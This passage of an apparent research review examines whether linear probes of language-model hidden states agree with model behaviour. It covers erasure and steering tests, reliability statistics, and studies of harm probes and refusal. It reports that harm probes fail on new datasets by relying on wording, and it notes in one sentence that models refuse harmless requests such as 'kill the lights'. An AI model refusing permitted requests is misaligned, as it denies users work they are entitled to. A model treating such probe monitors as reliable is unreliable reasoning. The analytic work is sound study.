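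The model's answers still seem to depend on something along this direction. When Liu erased the direction, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while erasing ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. (The erasure method was a form of mean projection, according to a footnote, although the abstract calls it LEACE.) That something may not be specific to the type of failure the probe was meant to detect, because the direction overlapped heavily with the general difference between right and wrong answers. Liu accepts that the direction could be part of how the model reasons correctly.

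Success was also unlikely because the probe read the last token of the completed response, after the model had made the mistake. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had started to answer, reached only 54.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a much stronger signal. They trained a 3-million-parameter model to play a numbers game in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack from a dead end. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the solution. Part of this rise is expected, because by then the model has written most of the solution.

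No steering direction helped consistently, whether it came from a probe, a difference between averages, or optimisation to make correct answers more likely. On one set of 256 problems, no reported version corrected more than five answers, and one that corrected five also made four correct ones wrong. But steering did change how long the solutions were and how often the model backtracked.

A model can rely on a signal about its own mistakes even if changing the signal doesn't fix them. For example, suppose a model uses the signal "this path can't reach the target" to decide when to backtrack. Steering the signal towards "on the right track" wouldn't fix the path, but it might make the model continue down a dead end. Checking whether steering changes backtracking in the predicted direction would therefore be a better test of reliance than checking whether it fixes mistakes.

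### Why a null result is weak evidence

If erasing a concept doesn't change a model's behaviour, the model may not use the concept, or it may have another copy. Suppose a model records whether a request is harmful in the hidden states of both the request's main verb and its last token. Each value is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and the model refuses if either value is 1, so setting only one of them to 0 doesn't change whether it refuses.

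| Intervention | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses | Helps |
| Set the verb's value to 0 | Refuses | Helps |
| Set the last token's value to 0 | Refuses | Helps |
| Set both values to 0 | Helps | Helps |
| Set either value to 1 | Refuses | Refuses |

If a model uses two copies of a concept and either is enough to produce a refusal, erasing only one has no effect. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model used neither.

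Steering would have revealed this, because setting one value to 1 makes the model refuse a harmless request. But steering would miss the model's reliance on each value if the model refused only when both were 1. Setting one value to 1 would then not make the model refuse a harmless request, whereas erasing one would stop it from refusing a harmful request. Using both interventions therefore catches cases that either would miss alone.

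Such redundancy is probably common. Barez and colleagues note that language models can represent the same information in many components. After the erasure, a researcher can look for surviving copies by fitting new probes at other tokens and later layers. If harm is still decodable there, both the erasure and the random control should cover those places too.

Null results can also come from tests that are too weak. Liu puts the power of each steering test at about 20%, so each would miss a real effect of the relevant size about four times out of five. Twenty-nine null results are better evidence than one, but they aren't independent, because the tests used largely the same questions and related directions. The choice of outcome also matters. Tiwari and colleagues counted flipped answers, and in two of their twelve categories of statements nothing flipped, possibly because the model's preference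 for its answer was too strong to reverse. Measuring the change in the probabilities of "True" and "False" could reveal smaller effects.

### Incomplete and unselective interventions

Tiwari and colleagues cite two requirements for these interventions from a 2025 paper by Canby and colleagues. An intervention should be complete, meaning it fully removes or changes the target concept, and selective, meaning it leaves unrelated information alone. If an erasure is incomplete, the model may use what is left, which can produce a false null result. If it also affects unrelated information, the output may change for that reason instead, which can produce a false positive.

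Researchers may have to choose between removing a property more completely and preserving more of the model's other information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues fitted new probes after each erasure. Probe accuracy on the 45 parts of speech fell from 90% to 10.8% with nullspace projection and to 16.7% with mean projection. Always guessing the most common tag would score 13.2%. Nullspace projection removed the property more completely, but did so by destroying almost everything else. Mean projection left a trace of the property and preserved most of BERT's ability to predict words.

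A researcher can check both requirements on the harm design. After erasing harm, they should find that a new harm probe does no better than chance and that probes for topic and wording work as well as before. These checks cover only linear information, so the model could still be using information about harm in a nonlinear way.

The same experiment can test whether the model relies on one encoding of harm across wordings. Suppose the researcher erases the direction found in orders, and the model stops refusing burglary orders but still refuses burglary stories. The researcher can then erase the direction found in stories, by itself and together with the one from orders. If erasing it by itself stops the refusals of stories, the model depends on different directions in the two wordings. If the refusals stop only when both directions are erased, either direction is enough for the model to refuse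 a story.

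## Comparing the two results on the same items

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) measured both answers and hidden states in an early study, *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They introduced ParaRel, a benchmark of paraphrased factual prompts built from 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. A pattern is a sentence with a gap. Patterns for the same relation paraphrase each other, so "Homeland originally aired on ..." and "Homeland premiered on ..." should get the same answer. They scored pairwise agreement on only 31 of the relations, because the other seven, such as "shares a border with", allow several correct answers.

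The seven models were versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which fill gaps in text and are far smaller than current LLMs. The most consistent one, BERT-large, gave matching answers to 61.1% of pairs of patterns, even though it only had to choose from a list of possible answers. Its consistency was 92% for capital cities but 44% for "owned by". It was more consistent about facts it got right at least once (65.2%) than about those it never got right (48.1%).

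Elazar and colleagues then clustered the last layer's hidden states at the gap. The clusters matched the sentence patterns better than they matched the subjects, so the hidden state for a question about one country's capital was usually closer to the state for the same question about another country than to the state for its own paraphrase. The strength of the clustering barely correlated with the consistency of the answers in every model but one, where the correlation was about 0.39.

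They suggest that distances between hidden states mostly reflect features that don't affect the answer. This is plausible, because the clusters appeared even for capital cities, where BERT-large's answers were highly consistent. But the near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each relation probably supplied only one data point. With 31 points, a true correlation of 0.3 would usually go undetected. The exception isn't convincing either, because seven independent tests would produce at least one result below the usual 5% threshold about 30% of the time even if no correlation existed.

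They also trained BERT-base on only three relations to give similar answer probabilities across patterns. On 25 other relations, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. When they left out BERT's ordinary training objective, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%. Comparing the hidden states before and after this training would test more directly whether those states matter for consistency than comparing different relations does.

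### Why one score can't be subtracted from the other

If a harm probe has an AUROC of 0.95 and the model's answers have a pairwise agreement of 0.80, the difference of 0.15 has no useful meaning. The AUROC compares the probe's scores on harmful and harmless requests, while the agreement compares the model's answers to different wordings of one request. A model that refuses everything has perfect agreement, but a probe that gives every request the same score has an AUROC of 0.5.

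A researcher should therefore first put both results on the same scale. For each scenario, they can record the probe's classification of each of the five wordings, using the same weights and threshold throughout, and then calculate the pairwise agreement between these classifications as they do for the answers.

Even scores on the same scale can differ because of the methods that produced them. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) gave models a real student's answers to one psychological questionnaire and asked them to answer six others as that student. Scores on different questionnaires were correlated among the 272 students, and Hsu and colleagues measured whether the models reproduced these correlations. They used a slope that is 1 if the models' correlations are as strong as the students' and above 1 if they are stronger. They also calculated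 this slope for responses that probes predicted from the models' hidden states.

For the smallest Llama model, the slope was 1.44 for the probe and 0.53 for the answers. The probing method alone could have produced the slope of 1.44. Hsu and colleagues also ran it on artificial data whose true slope was 1, and it gave about 1.0 when the data contained little noise and about 1.5 when they contained a lot. The gap between the two slopes therefore doesn't establish that the model represents strong correlations and then fails to express them.

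### Comparing one item at a time

Suppose a researcher tests 100 scenarios and calls a result stable if all five wordings get the same verdict. The probe's verdict is stable on 90 scenarios, the model's answer is stable on 70, and both are stable on 66:

| | Answer stable | Answer unstable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's verdict stable | 66 | 24 | 90 |
| Probe's verdict unstable | 4 | 6 | 10 |
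| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The overlap of 66 looks impressive until one considers that 63 would be expected by chance (90% of 70). The phi coefficient, which is an ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, is

$$\phi = \frac{66 \times 6 - 24 \times 4}{\sqrt{90 \times 10 \times 70 \times 30}} = \frac{300}{1{,}375} \approx 0.22$$

This is a weak relationship. If the two kinds of instability were unrelated, they would still overlap on six or more scenarios about 4% of the time.

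Researchers can't work out any of this from the totals alone. With the same totals of 90 and 70, both results could be stable on as few as 60 scenarios or as many as 70, and phi could be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.51. Phi can't reach 1 because 10 scenarios have an unstable verdict and 30 have an unstable answer. Researchers should therefore publish the table as well as the coefficient.

An unstable probe verdict is a warning sign that the model's answer may be unstable too. In the table, the answer is unstable on 60% of the scenarios where the verdict is unstable, compared with 27% of the others. But 24 of the 30 unstable answers occur where the verdict is stable, so a change in how the model encodes harm, at least as this probe measures it, can't be the main explanation for those 24.

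The probe's classifications and the model's answers can also be equally inconsistent on a scenario because of different wordings. Suppose the probe classifies every version of the burglary request as harmful except the story, while the model refuses every version except the formal email. Each is consistent on 6 of the 10 pairs of wordings. The researcher should therefore check whether the probe's classification and the model's answer change together from prompt to prompt.

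Scenarios that are borderline cases of harm, such as a request for a dangerous diet plan, may produce unstable verdicts and unstable answers even if neither causes the other. If people have labelled the scenarios, the researcher can check whether the correlation remains among those with clear labels.

### How noise limits the correlation

Noise in either measurement weakens the correlation between them. Reliability measures how much of the variation between items would reappear if the researcher repeated the measurement. It is 1 if there is no noise and 0 if there is nothing else. If the noise in the two measurements is independent, then

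$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{probe}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{answers}}}$$

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the square root of their product is $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$. Even if the stability of the encoding completely determined the stability of the answers, the expected correlation would be only 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.32 would suggest a true correlation of about 0.5.

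To estimate reliability, a researcher can split the wordings into two halves, score each item's stability on each half, and calculate the correlation $r$ between the two sets of scores. The full set is more reliable than either half, and the standard estimate of its reliability is $2r/(1+r)$. The correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 in *The Missing Minimal Pair* would therefore correspond to 0.75 to 0.82.

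Shared noise, by contrast, inflates the correlation. For example, a bad paraphrase that changes who owns the house may change both the probe's output and the model's answer. One solution is to measure the probe's stability on half of the wordings and the answers' stability on the other half, then swap the halves.

Correcting for noise can also change how we interpret a comparison with people. Noise in the students' questionnaires weakens the correlations between questionnaires, which could make a model seem to exaggerate those correlations. When Hsu and colleagues corrected the human correlations, the slopes for models with at least 7 billion parameters fell to between 1.19 and 1.39, so noise in the human data explains only part of the exaggeration.

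### Comparing models and stages of training

Researchers can also compare whole models to see whether those with a more organised encoding behave differently. Hsu and colleagues compared 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, seven base and seven instruct (chat) models. For each of 16 psychological traits, such as loneliness or extraversion, they found a direction by contrasting prompts with high and low scores on that trait. They then measured how closely the cosines between the directions matched the correlations between the traits in people.

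Across the 14 models, this match correlated at 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.87) with how strongly the model's answers exaggerated the human correlations. Model size doesn't seem to explain the relationship, because the correlation was 0.69 after controlling for it. The correlation was 0.90 among the seven instruct models and 0.17 among the seven base models.

The connection between encoding and behaviour may not be limited to instruct models. With seven models in each group, the difference between the two correlations was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). The match was also 0.14 or less in every base model, which leaves little variation to correlate with behaviour. One of these base models, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, still exaggerated the human correlations, with a slope of 1.28, so a model can evidently produce this pattern in its answers without the organised directions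 that this method looks for.

These correlations compare models, so they can't show which items a model will answer inconsistently. They also concern how strongly traits are related rather than how stable the answers are. Hsu and colleagues do not claim that the directions produce the answers.

Researchers can also compare the two results over the course of training to see whether the encoding or the behaviour appears first. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, using copies of Pythia-410M saved at different points in training. A probe used the hidden state just before a verb to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. The behavioural test measured whether the model preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The probe improved fastest around step 297, and the behaviour around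 step 1,414.

This suggests that a model can encode a distinction before it uses it well. If so, a model with stable encoding but unstable answers may sometimes still be learning. But Wang and colleagues used different sentences for the probe and the behavioural test, so the behavioural sentences may have been harder. The probe also reached 93% accuracy only after about 1,000 steps, and a classifier that saw just the last token before the verb scored 84.7%. Wang and colleagues subtracted the score on a control task, which should remove much of the effect of this shortcut. Still, the result comes from one small model and one grammatical rule.

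In the same paper, the model's predictions came to resemble the overall frequencies of tokens in ordinary text early in training. The predictions then became less like these frequencies and more specific to the context, but probes could still recover the frequencies from the hidden states.

### A correct count and a wrong answer

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appeared in a space-separated list of ten apples. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. The two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

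Probes could nevertheless recover the count from the hidden states of the models that failed, explaining 95% to 99.7% of the variation in the count at the layers where the wrong answer took over. In each model, the wrong answer came from an MLP about 85–93% of the way through the layers. Venkatesh concludes that these models represent the count correctly and that a later computation overwrites it.

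The evidence doesn't fully establish that the probes detected the count. Venkatesh fitted them to 13 prompts with 3 to 15 repeated words, in which the count rose with the length of the list, so a probe that detected only the length of the prompt would have done just as well. Ten-word lists that each contain the word "apple" a different number of times would show whether a probe detects the count or the length.

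The interventions are also inconclusive. Removing the responsible MLP's output in Llama-3.2-1B never produced the right answer. The answer stayed at 8 for a list of ten and changed from 8 to 16 for lists of twelve and fifteen. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the MLP's output with its average on lists of different words produced the answer 11 for a list of eleven, but also for a list of ten. So the MLPs affect the answers, but the experiments don't show that the correct count would otherwise reach the output.

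The answers also depended on the format of the prompt. Putting commas between the words corrected the count in Llama-3.2-3B but not in Llama-3.2-1B, and the paper gives conflicting results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, 10, 8, 10 and 8 to five phrasings of the question, so only 2 of the 10 pairs of answers match. Testing one frozen probe on all five phrasings would show whether the encoding of the count is more stable than the answers.

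### Probes and answers on 2,000 shared items

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, matched the two measurements more closely. They gave eight models text descriptions of technical drawings, which listed each shape with its coordinates. The task was to choose the relation between two shapes from eight options, such as "parallel", "tangent" and "no constraint". For each model, they tested the probe and the model's own answers on the same 2,000 pairs of shapes, with the same options and scoring rule.

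The score was macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each option and averages the results across options. Guessing scores about 0.125. The probes scored 0.683 to 0.725, and the models' answers scored 0.028 to 0.344. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time.

The items and the scoring were the same, but the preparation was not. The probes had learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the models had seen none. Liang and colleagues ran several further tests that help to interpret the gap:

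| Test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Probes on the same models with random weights | 0.475–0.546 |
| Linear classifier on the drawings' raw numbers | 0.372 |
| Nonlinear classifier on the drawings' raw numbers | about 0.70 |
| Models' answers, after correcting for a bias towards certain options | 0.142–0.380 |
| Probes trained on only 400 examples (three models) | 0.611–0.627 |
| Answers after training the model itself on 400 examples (same three models) | 0.637–0.699 |

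The first three rows show that training on text made the relations easier for a linear probe to read, although a good enough classifier could have recovered them from the drawing. The fourth row shows that a preference for certain options explains some, but not most, of the gap.

The last two rows most affect how the results should be interpreted. With the same 400 examples as the probes, the models answered at least as well. The models may already have contained the information without being able to express it in these labels, but training may also have changed how they represented the relations. Either way, the original gap was partly due to the probes having labelled examples.

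Liang and colleagues also tried to steer the answers from "no constraint" to "parallel". This worked in at most 7% of cases, no more reliably than steering in random directions. In another experiment, they added noise to one shape and then restored its original hidden state. Restoring it often recovered the probe's prediction, which shows what the probe depends on. They didn't test whether it also recovered the model's answer, so it's unknown whether the answer depends on the same information.

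### What a model reports and what it chooses

A comparison between encoding and behaviour also depends on which behaviour the researcher measures. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the models' answers to questionnaires about their willingness to take risks and their choices in two gambling tasks, such as how many cards to turn over when one card might lose the round.

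They built directions from three main sources and counted how often each had a clearly larger effect than random directions:

| Source of the direction | Moved the questionnaire answers | Moved the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person or personality | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a task | Weak and inconsistent effects | 16 of 16 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a task | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |

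A researcher who found a "risk-taking" direction from personality descriptions and checked it against a questionnaire would conclude that the model relies on it. Checking it against gambling tasks would suggest that it doesn't. Each conclusion could be right for the kind of output tested.

The directions from task instructions seem to connect the two, but only 32% of their effect on choices remained after Kocielnik and colleagues removed components related to surface cues, mainly words about larger or smaller quantities. The directions from the model's own choices kept just 7% of their effect when tested on the other gambling task. So none of the directions behaves like a single disposition to take risks.

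Kocielnik and colleagues could combine two directions to make a model report more risk-taking while choosing more cautiously, or the reverse. This worked for 69–89% of the relevant combinations, depending on the model. Agreement between a model's reports and choices is therefore weak evidence that they have a common cause inside the model. The study covers only one trait and single decisions, and reports and choices might be more closely linked in long tasks.

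### The same components at different strengths

A model with a stable encoding can still give unstable answers if it uses the same components for every prompt but activates them more strongly for some. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this in simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. Some prompts described the task ("The capital city of Japan is"), and others gave examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Accuracy on the same words could differ by a factor of four between prompts.

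The components were attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention mechanism in each layer. Yang and colleagues compared each head's output with the vectors for the words in the vocabulary, much as the model does when it picks its next token. For some heads, the closest words described the task. For one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they included "cities" whether the prompt described the capital-city task or gave examples of it, and "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker. On average across 17 tasks, 73% of these task heads were the same for descriptions and examples.

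Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the task heads, and produced larger outputs from them, than prompts that failed. To test whether this difference affected the answers, Yang and colleagues took the heads' average outputs from successful prompts, copied them into prompts that had failed, and scaled them up. This corrected some of the failures and made other heads, which retrieve facts about the subject, more likely to retrieve the right fact.

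The heads for a task can activate less when the prompt also fits a competing task. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. The intended answer was its maker, Dodge, but the model answered "America". North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country, so that example fits two tasks. Prompts like this activated the "maker" heads less and the "country" heads more.

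A probe could miss this. Suppose the model names the maker whenever its "maker" signal is stronger than its "country" signal, which is 2. One prompt produces a "maker" signal of 3 and another produces 1.5. A probe that detects the "maker" task at any value above 1 detects it in both prompts, but the model answers only the first one correctly. Comparing the probe's scores as well as its yes-or-no results would reveal the difference.

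Yang and colleagues present this as a partial mechanism. Activating the task heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Scaling up the outputs also has the drawbacks of strong steering. The main tasks can all be named in a word or two, which may not be true of a concept like harm.

### What to check when the results disagree

When a probe and a model's answers disagree, it is best to start with the explanations that are easiest to rule out, because later tests are hard to interpret if an earlier problem remains.

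| Step | What to check | What it means if this explains the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Items and noise | Repeat identical prompts, reread the paraphrases and estimate both reliabilities | The disagreement says little about the concept |
| 2. The probe | Test other layers, the threshold, superficial classifiers, random weights and a probe fitted to several wordings | The probe missed a common encoding or detected something else |
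| 3. The answer format | Change the labels, correct for favourite answers, give a few examples and allow free text | The model can make the distinction, but the format hid it |
| 4. Reliance | Intervene on the hidden states in both wordings | The result shows where the encoding and the answer come apart |

Suppose that, of the 24 scenarios with a stable verdict and an unstable answer, nine also get different answers when the researcher repeats an identical prompt, and two have a story version that changes who owns the house. On three of the other 13, the probe gives the same verdict to the harmless partner, so the verdict's stability probably reflects the topic. Four of the remaining ten get stable answers when the model writes "true" or "false" instead of choosing a letter, which leaves six scenarios that need an intervention.

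Suppose that, for these six, the model refuses the order but writes the story. The probe's score is about the same for both wordings, so copying it from one to the other would change almost nothing. The researcher can instead swap the value along the harm direction between each harmful request and its harmless partner, separately for orders and stories, and measure how much the probability of a refusal changes.

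| Effect on orders | Effect on stories | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Similar | The model relies on the encoding in both wordings, but something else in the stories outweighs it |
| Clear | Little or none | The model relies on the encoding in orders and much less in stories |
| Little or none | Little or none | The model probably refuses for another reason, unless the test was too weak or the model has another copy of the information |

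If the first row applies, the researcher can look for the competing influence by copying other parts of the hidden state from the order into the story, one layer at a time. If copying a part restores the refusal, that part helps explain why the refusal was missing. For example, it might carry a weaker signal for "write a story".

The probe needs further testing on the four scenarios where the model's answer is stable but the probe's verdict is not. If a new probe fitted to four of the wordings works on the fifth, the first probe was too narrow and the model may use a common encoding for all five. If the new probe fails whichever wording is held out, but probes fitted to each wording separately work, it becomes more likely that the model encodes the concept differently for different wordings.

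## Harm, self and human as test cases

Researchers have studied harm, self and human to very different degrees. They have built many probes for harm, but few studies also measure the model's answers or test whether the model relies on what the probe detects. For self, one study of how models recognise their own messages combines a probe with both of these checks. No study appears to compare answers with hidden states for the concept of a human being.

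### Harm probes that fail on new data

Wang and colleagues fitted harm probes in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to separate Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, from one of two datasets of harmful requests. On held-out items from the same datasets, every probe was right at least 98.8% of the time. On other datasets, most of them missed the majority of harmful requests. The table shows how often four of the fourteen probes called a request harmful:

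| Model and harmful training data | Harmless requests (Dolly) | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Harmful requests (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BeaverTailsEval | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

A misplaced threshold could explain some of the misses, but not all. If a probe ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, it should flag a larger share of the harmful ones at any threshold. But nine of the fourteen probes flagged a larger share of the harmless requests in Dolly than of the harmful ones in HarmBench. Reading a different layer or using a nonlinear probe didn't solve the problem.

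To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless but keep the grammar. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes in three models still classified 63–92% of these cleaned requests as harmful. When GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned requests, the share fell to 0–17%. The probes evidently relied heavily on the phrasing of requests in the harmful datasets. Some of the cleaned requests may have been nonsense, though, because the prompt for GPT-4o gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money".

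Three of the models did much better when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a request was safe, correctly classifying 96.5–99.8% of the harmful requests and 99.8–100% of the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to detect this.

This is plausible, but the models had an easier test than the probes. They classified only the original datasets, where a model could also do well by relying on wording. They didn't classify the cleaned requests or harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process", 40–80% of which the probes flagged. The probes also read hidden states from plain requests, while the models answered an explicit question about safety, and a model might work out whether a request is harmful only when asked.

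The study measured answers in a single format and didn't intervene on the hidden states. It shows that these probes measure harm poorly, but it doesn't show whether the models encode harm consistently or rely on that encoding.

### Fifty-five kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and data theft. They trained each probe on only ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones from Alpaca. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data of the same kind.

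For new data, a prompt counted as harmful if any of the 55 probes classified it as harmful. In Llama's middle layers, this rule recognised HarmBench's harmful requests well, but in the earliest and latest layers it often classified them as safe. It did much worse overall in Qwen2-7B-Instruct, again because it classified too many harmful requests as safe. This is surprising because a rule that any one of 55 probes can trigger should tend to produce too many false alarms. The harmless test items were school maths problems, which are so unlike harmful requests that they are a weak test for false alarms.

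Shah and colleagues also found that the 55 directions in Llama lay almost along a single line. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for 95% of their combined squared length. They take this as evidence that harm has a simple linear structure, but the same result could arise because every probe compared harmful prompts with harmless ones from the same dataset, Alpaca. Suppose the probes for scams and weapons have the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1). The first coordinate accounts for 200 of the total squared length of 202, or 99%. It may represent harm or any other difference between the harmful dataset and Alpaca. Subtracting the average direction before the calculation would show how much the directions for different kinds of harm vary.

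When Shah and colleagues erased all 55 directions, the share of safe responses to 100 harmful requests rose only from 89% to 91%. However, after they erased a probe's direction, a new probe could still detect the same kind of harm, so the model may have used the information that remained. Steering along the main direction had a much larger effect and, in the best setting, made every response safe.

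The change in responses alone doesn't show whether this steering made the model see the requests as more harmful or less. If the direction marks a request as harmful, pushing hidden states towards "harmless" should make the model more willing to help. But the method Shah and colleagues used to find the main direction doesn't determine which end means "harmful".

### Polarity-aware probing

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) tests whether a probe treats opposing statements coherently. It extends the method of Burns and colleagues, which compares statements with their negations.

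They started with pairs such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" (safe) and "Women are too emotional to lead" (harmful). They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement, and the probe gave each of the four texts a value between 0 and 1. Let $s_Y$ and $s_N$ be the values for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and $h_Y$ and $h_N$ the values for the harmful one. Accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so $s_Y$ should be close to $h_N$, and $s_N$ close to $h_Y$. Polar Consistency measures how far the values depart from this:

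$$PC = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_Y - h_N)^2 + (s_N - h_Y)^2\right] \cdot \mathrm{sign}(s_Y - h_Y) \cdot \mathrm{sign}(h_N - s_N)$$

The two signs make the score negative if the probe favours the safe statement with one ending and the harmful statement with the other. The Contradiction Index measures how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

$$CI = s_Y h_Y + s_N h_N$$

The first three rows below are examples from the paper:

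| Pattern | $s_Y$ | $s_N$ | $h_Y$ | $h_N$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement, rejects the harmful one | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement, rejects the safe one | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Accepts both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Gives every text the same value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

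Polar Consistency is best when it is close to zero. But a probe that has learned nothing also scores zero, so the score is meaningful only alongside the Contradiction Index. Both scores look good when the probe consistently favours harmful statements, so researchers need to report accuracy as well. Among layers of the larger models where accuracy was at least 75%, the median Contradiction Index was 0.41, closer to the uninformative value of 0.5 than to 0, so the separation was usually modest.

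Sadiekh and colleagues also tested whether the probes responded to the meaning of negation. They built 625 pairs in which one statement negates the other. "Not" appeared in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so its presence barely predicted the label. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", so "Theft is not acceptable" would become "Theft is ttt acceptable". If the probes had responded only to an extra word in that position, the replacement should have made little difference.

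In models with at least 2 billion parameters, replacing "not" with a string like "ttt" changed Polar Consistency by 0.274 and the Contradiction Index by 0.322 on average. The negated pairs differed from a more varied set of pairs by only 0.030 and 0.073 on the same measures. This is good evidence that "not" affects the probes' results. But a string like "ttt" may disrupt the sentence in other ways, so a cleaner test would replace "not" with an ordinary word that doesn't reverse the meaning, such as "indeed".

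The control also can't show that the concept is harm. Many harmful statements in such pairs are also false, so a truth probe would give similar results. Distinguishing harm from truth would require a dataset that includes true statements that help someone do harm and false statements that harm nobody.

Sadiekh and colleagues say the method captures signals that don't appear in a model's output. But they didn't measure output or intervene on hidden states, so their results concern only how coherent the encoding is.

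### Harm and refusal

Researchers often use refusal to measure whether a model classifies a request as harmful. But a model may refuse a request that it classifies as harmless, such as a question about how to "kill the lights" in a room. It may also refuse for a reason unrelated to harm, such as a rule against giving medical advice, or help with a request that it would label harmful if asked.

Zhao and colleagues looked for such cases in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the last token of the request, the hidden states grouped by harm, but a few tokens later they grouped by refusal. A probe meant to measure harm can therefore measure refusal instead if the researcher applies it at too late a token.

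To test the difference with steering, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether harmless requests could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Steering along the harm direction tended to produce answers such as "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction still produced "No". If the harm direction had only made the models refuse, it would have produced "No" too.

The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" can mean that the request is harmless or that the model refuses to answer. Asking the opposite question as well would separate the possibilities:

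| What the steering changes | "Could this request cause harm?" | "Is this request harmless?" |
|---|---|---|
| The model's judgment of harm | Yes | No |
| A tendency to refuse or say no | No | No |
| A tendency to agree | Yes | Yes |

The evidence is still better than for most harm probes, because Zhao and colleagues measured hidden states, refusals and stated judgments, and also ran interventions. They found that harm directions differed more between risk categories than refusal directions did. This fits poorly with the single line that Shah and colleagues found, though the shared harmless prompts may explain part of the disagreement.

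A researcher should record both whether the model refuses a request and whether it calls the request harmful. If paraphrasing the request changes the refusal but not the judgment, the model's concept of harm may be stable even though its behaviour isn't.

### Moral concepts other than harm

A probe for harm may also detect wrongdoing in general. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They compared short scenarios to find a direction for each concern in 14 models, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

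In the seven base models, all five directions separated posts about the relevant concern from others, but some did barely better than guessing, with the lowest AUROC just above 0.55. Steering along a direction shifted the relevant questionnaire answers as expected in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. This doesn't show that the directions would change what a model does, because steering can shift questionnaire answers without affecting choices, as Kocielnik and colleagues found for risk-taking.

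Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as evidence that morality has several dimensions and doesn't reduce to harm. Their method partly builds in this result, because it finds each direction by contrasting one concern with other categories. But the directions also transfer to Reddit posts, which suggests that they aren't only an artefact of the scenarios. A test set for harm should therefore include acts that many people consider wrong but that hurt nobody, such as burning a flag in private. A harm probe that responds to these acts is probably detecting moral disapproval.

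### A mark on the model's own messages

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, studied whether models distinguish their own messages from those of others. They set aside the question of consciousness and defined two properties that they could measure:

- A self-index is a difference in the hidden states that marks a message as the model's own.
- Self-reference is the ability to recognise such a message when asked who wrote it.

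The test used 150 neutral texts, each placed in a conversation as a message from the assistant (the model's own role), the user, or the system, which normally gives the developer's instructions. Only the role changed. The model hadn't written the texts, so the test measures whether the model keeps track of roles in a conversation, not whether it can recognise its own style.

To look for a self-index, Li and colleagues calculated

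$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

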